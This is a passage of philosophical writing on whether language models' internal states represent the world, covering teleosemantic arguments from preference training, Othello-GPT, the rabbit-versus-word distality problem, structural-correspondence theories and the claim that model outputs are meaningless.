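Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the further training that developers give chatbots. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and the training makes similar answers more probable. It preserves internal states that carry information about the facts because they help produce such answers. This gives those states the function of carrying that information, and the model can misrepresent the facts when they fail to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this conclusion to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

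Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal training procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. Even simple animals have states with content. Schüle (2024) suggests in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that this training mainly controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations. However, a state can acquire a new function without changing much if it persists for a new reason. To use this reply, the defender needs evidence that the training would have weakened or removed the state if the state had not helped with accuracy.

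Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough. People can describe one situation in countless ways, so keeping track of the situation is more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers found patterns of activity that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

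The experiment shows that the model uses these patterns, but a game is an unusually easy case. The rules and the list of moves together determine the position of every piece. Whenever the pattern matches the board, it also matches a complicated property of the list, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Text about rabbits is different because it can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that prediction probably produces content about the world only in limited domains.

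Their theory also implies that nobody can discover a model's content just by examining its parameters. Suppose one model goes through both stages of training, and another goes through only the first but by coincidence ends up with identical parameters. States that got their content from the second stage in one model would lack that content in the other. This is the same dependence on history that made Swampman a problem.

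The account in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) would avoid the dependence on training history. On this account, a system has whatever function people design, deploy or use it to perform, and its parts have the function of contributing in the way they do. Engineers need not know how the parts work. Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and certain minerals had the function of forming the tiny plates that made it durable, although no Roman knew this. If people use a chatbot to answer questions about animals, a state that helps by carrying information about rabbits has the function of carrying that information.

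Basing a machine's content on the functions people intend it to have fits the aims of researchers who study how models work, but it is not a rival to phenomenal determinacy, because those intentions already have content. A defender of phenomenal determinacy can say that the intentions get their content from consciousness and that the machine's content derives from them, as a printed sentence's does.

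### Rabbits or the word "rabbit"?

Rabbits are connected to the model's state that becomes active for "rabbit" through the people who saw rabbits, what they wrote, and the tokens the model receives. Whether that state represents rabbits or only the word is therefore the same distality problem that arose for the frog, and we can try the same solutions.

Dretske's solution was to look for different routes to the same state. The model's state might also respond to "bunny", to the French *lapin*, and to a description of a burrowing animal with long ears, in which case it would not represent the word "rabbit" alone. But the kangaroo rat's two routes had only the snake in common, whereas the model's routes all pass through text that people use to talk about rabbits. Dretske's solution therefore leaves both rabbits and talk about rabbits as candidates for what the state represents.

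On Neander's solution, the frog responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to prey. The order is reversed in a model trained only to predict words, because if it tracks facts about rabbits, it does so as a means of making those predictions.

Theories like Millikan's explain a state's content by what its users need to succeed. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), applies a theory of this type to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and concludes that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also thinks that they direct the processes that use them, and that changes in the vectors correspond systematically to changes in what they represent, as with a bee's dance. An earlier abstract with the same title, from Umeå University, identifies the case as Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm with no later stage of training on people's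 preferences. Mallory's conclusion therefore does not conflict with the claim that such training can produce content about rabbits.

The kind of training could matter. Rabbits, like hares, are lagomorphs, not rodents. Suppose, to take an example with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 passages about how rabbits are classified wrongly call them rodents and the other 30 call them lagomorphs.

| What training rewards | The answer it favours | What success depends on |
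|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | "rodents", with a probability of 0.7 | What people write |
| Approval from judges who share the mistake | "rodents" | What the judges believe |
| Approval from judges who check the facts | "lagomorphs" | What the judges approve, and so what rabbits are |

Only the last kind of training supports the claim that the state has the function of tracking rabbits. Even then, a sceptic can say that the state's function is to win approval, because approval is what adjusts the model. The defender has to reply that the judges approved those answers because the answers were true. Critics of teleosemantics deny that such explanations determine a single content, as they do in the case of the frog's prey.

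Coelho Mollo and Millière do not try to answer these critics. In a footnote, they call metaphysical worries about determinate content misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They also allow, in their blog post, that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training rewards things so different from those that mattered to our ancestors. So if their arguments succeed, they show that some of a model's states are about the world, but not that any of them is determinately about rabbits.

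### Maps that fit too much

A theory based on structural correspondence compares a model's internal states to a map. Iwan Williams reviews evidence that relations among these states mirror relations among things outside the model. In one study, the names of similar colours produced similar patterns of activity, so the patterns partly matched a standard three-dimensional colour chart. In another, researchers could read the approximate dates of events and locations of landmarks from a model's internal activity.

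Such matches are not enough for content. As Iwan Williams points out, they are so common that a theory based on them alone would give every structure radically indeterminate content. A suitable rearrangement of the colours would also produce a match, as in Putnam's permutations. Theorists therefore also require the system to use the match, so that its success at some task depends on how close the match is. Rats appear to meet this condition when they plan a route, because the links among certain brain cells mirror the distances between places.

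On a theory of this kind, whether a language model represents the world depends on its task. The way people use colour words may mirror the colours, so a model that matches the pattern of words could also match the colours. If its task is to predict text, however, its success may depend only on matching the words, and the match with the colours would be a by-product. Iwan Williams, who assumes for the sake of argument that such a theory is correct, concludes that it is "a live empirical possibility" that text-based models represent the world, provided that they perform tasks whose success depends on matching the world.

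### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a model produces has no literal meaning:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, so her intention appears to have settled what "bat" meant. They extend this to all expressions, because any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations and speakers' intentions determine which conventions apply. They allow that someone who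 merely repeats a remark about a bat can rely on the original speaker's intention, and that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

Neither premise mentions consciousness. An intention is a state with content, so whether a model could have one depends partly on which theory of content is correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing out that models learn only from text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute that inference. Models also process an ambiguous word differently in different contexts. In Schüle's example, "play" gets one vector in a sentence about children and another in a phrase about the theatre. If such vectors had content, they could serve some of the function of Sita's intention, but a state that distinguishes two senses of a word is not an intention to communicate one of them.

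Pautz claims that a robot without experience admits many equally good interpretations, and the case looks even stronger for a text-only model. The robot at least has sensors and limbs, so its states could have the function of responding to approaching rocks. A state in the model could be about rabbits, about talk of rabbits, or about what judges approve of, and the model's training may not determine which.

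However, the two sides explain this indeterminacy differently. On a causal or functional theory, the model's training and links to the world are too limited, so better training and links could reduce the indeterminacy. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent systems that learn from images, language and a robot's movements, and whose training preserves states that help them act successfully. If such a system learned to pick up cups, some of its states could acquire the function of tracking cups and not just the word "cup". On Pautz's view, such training would give the system determinate beliefs only if it also made the system conscious.
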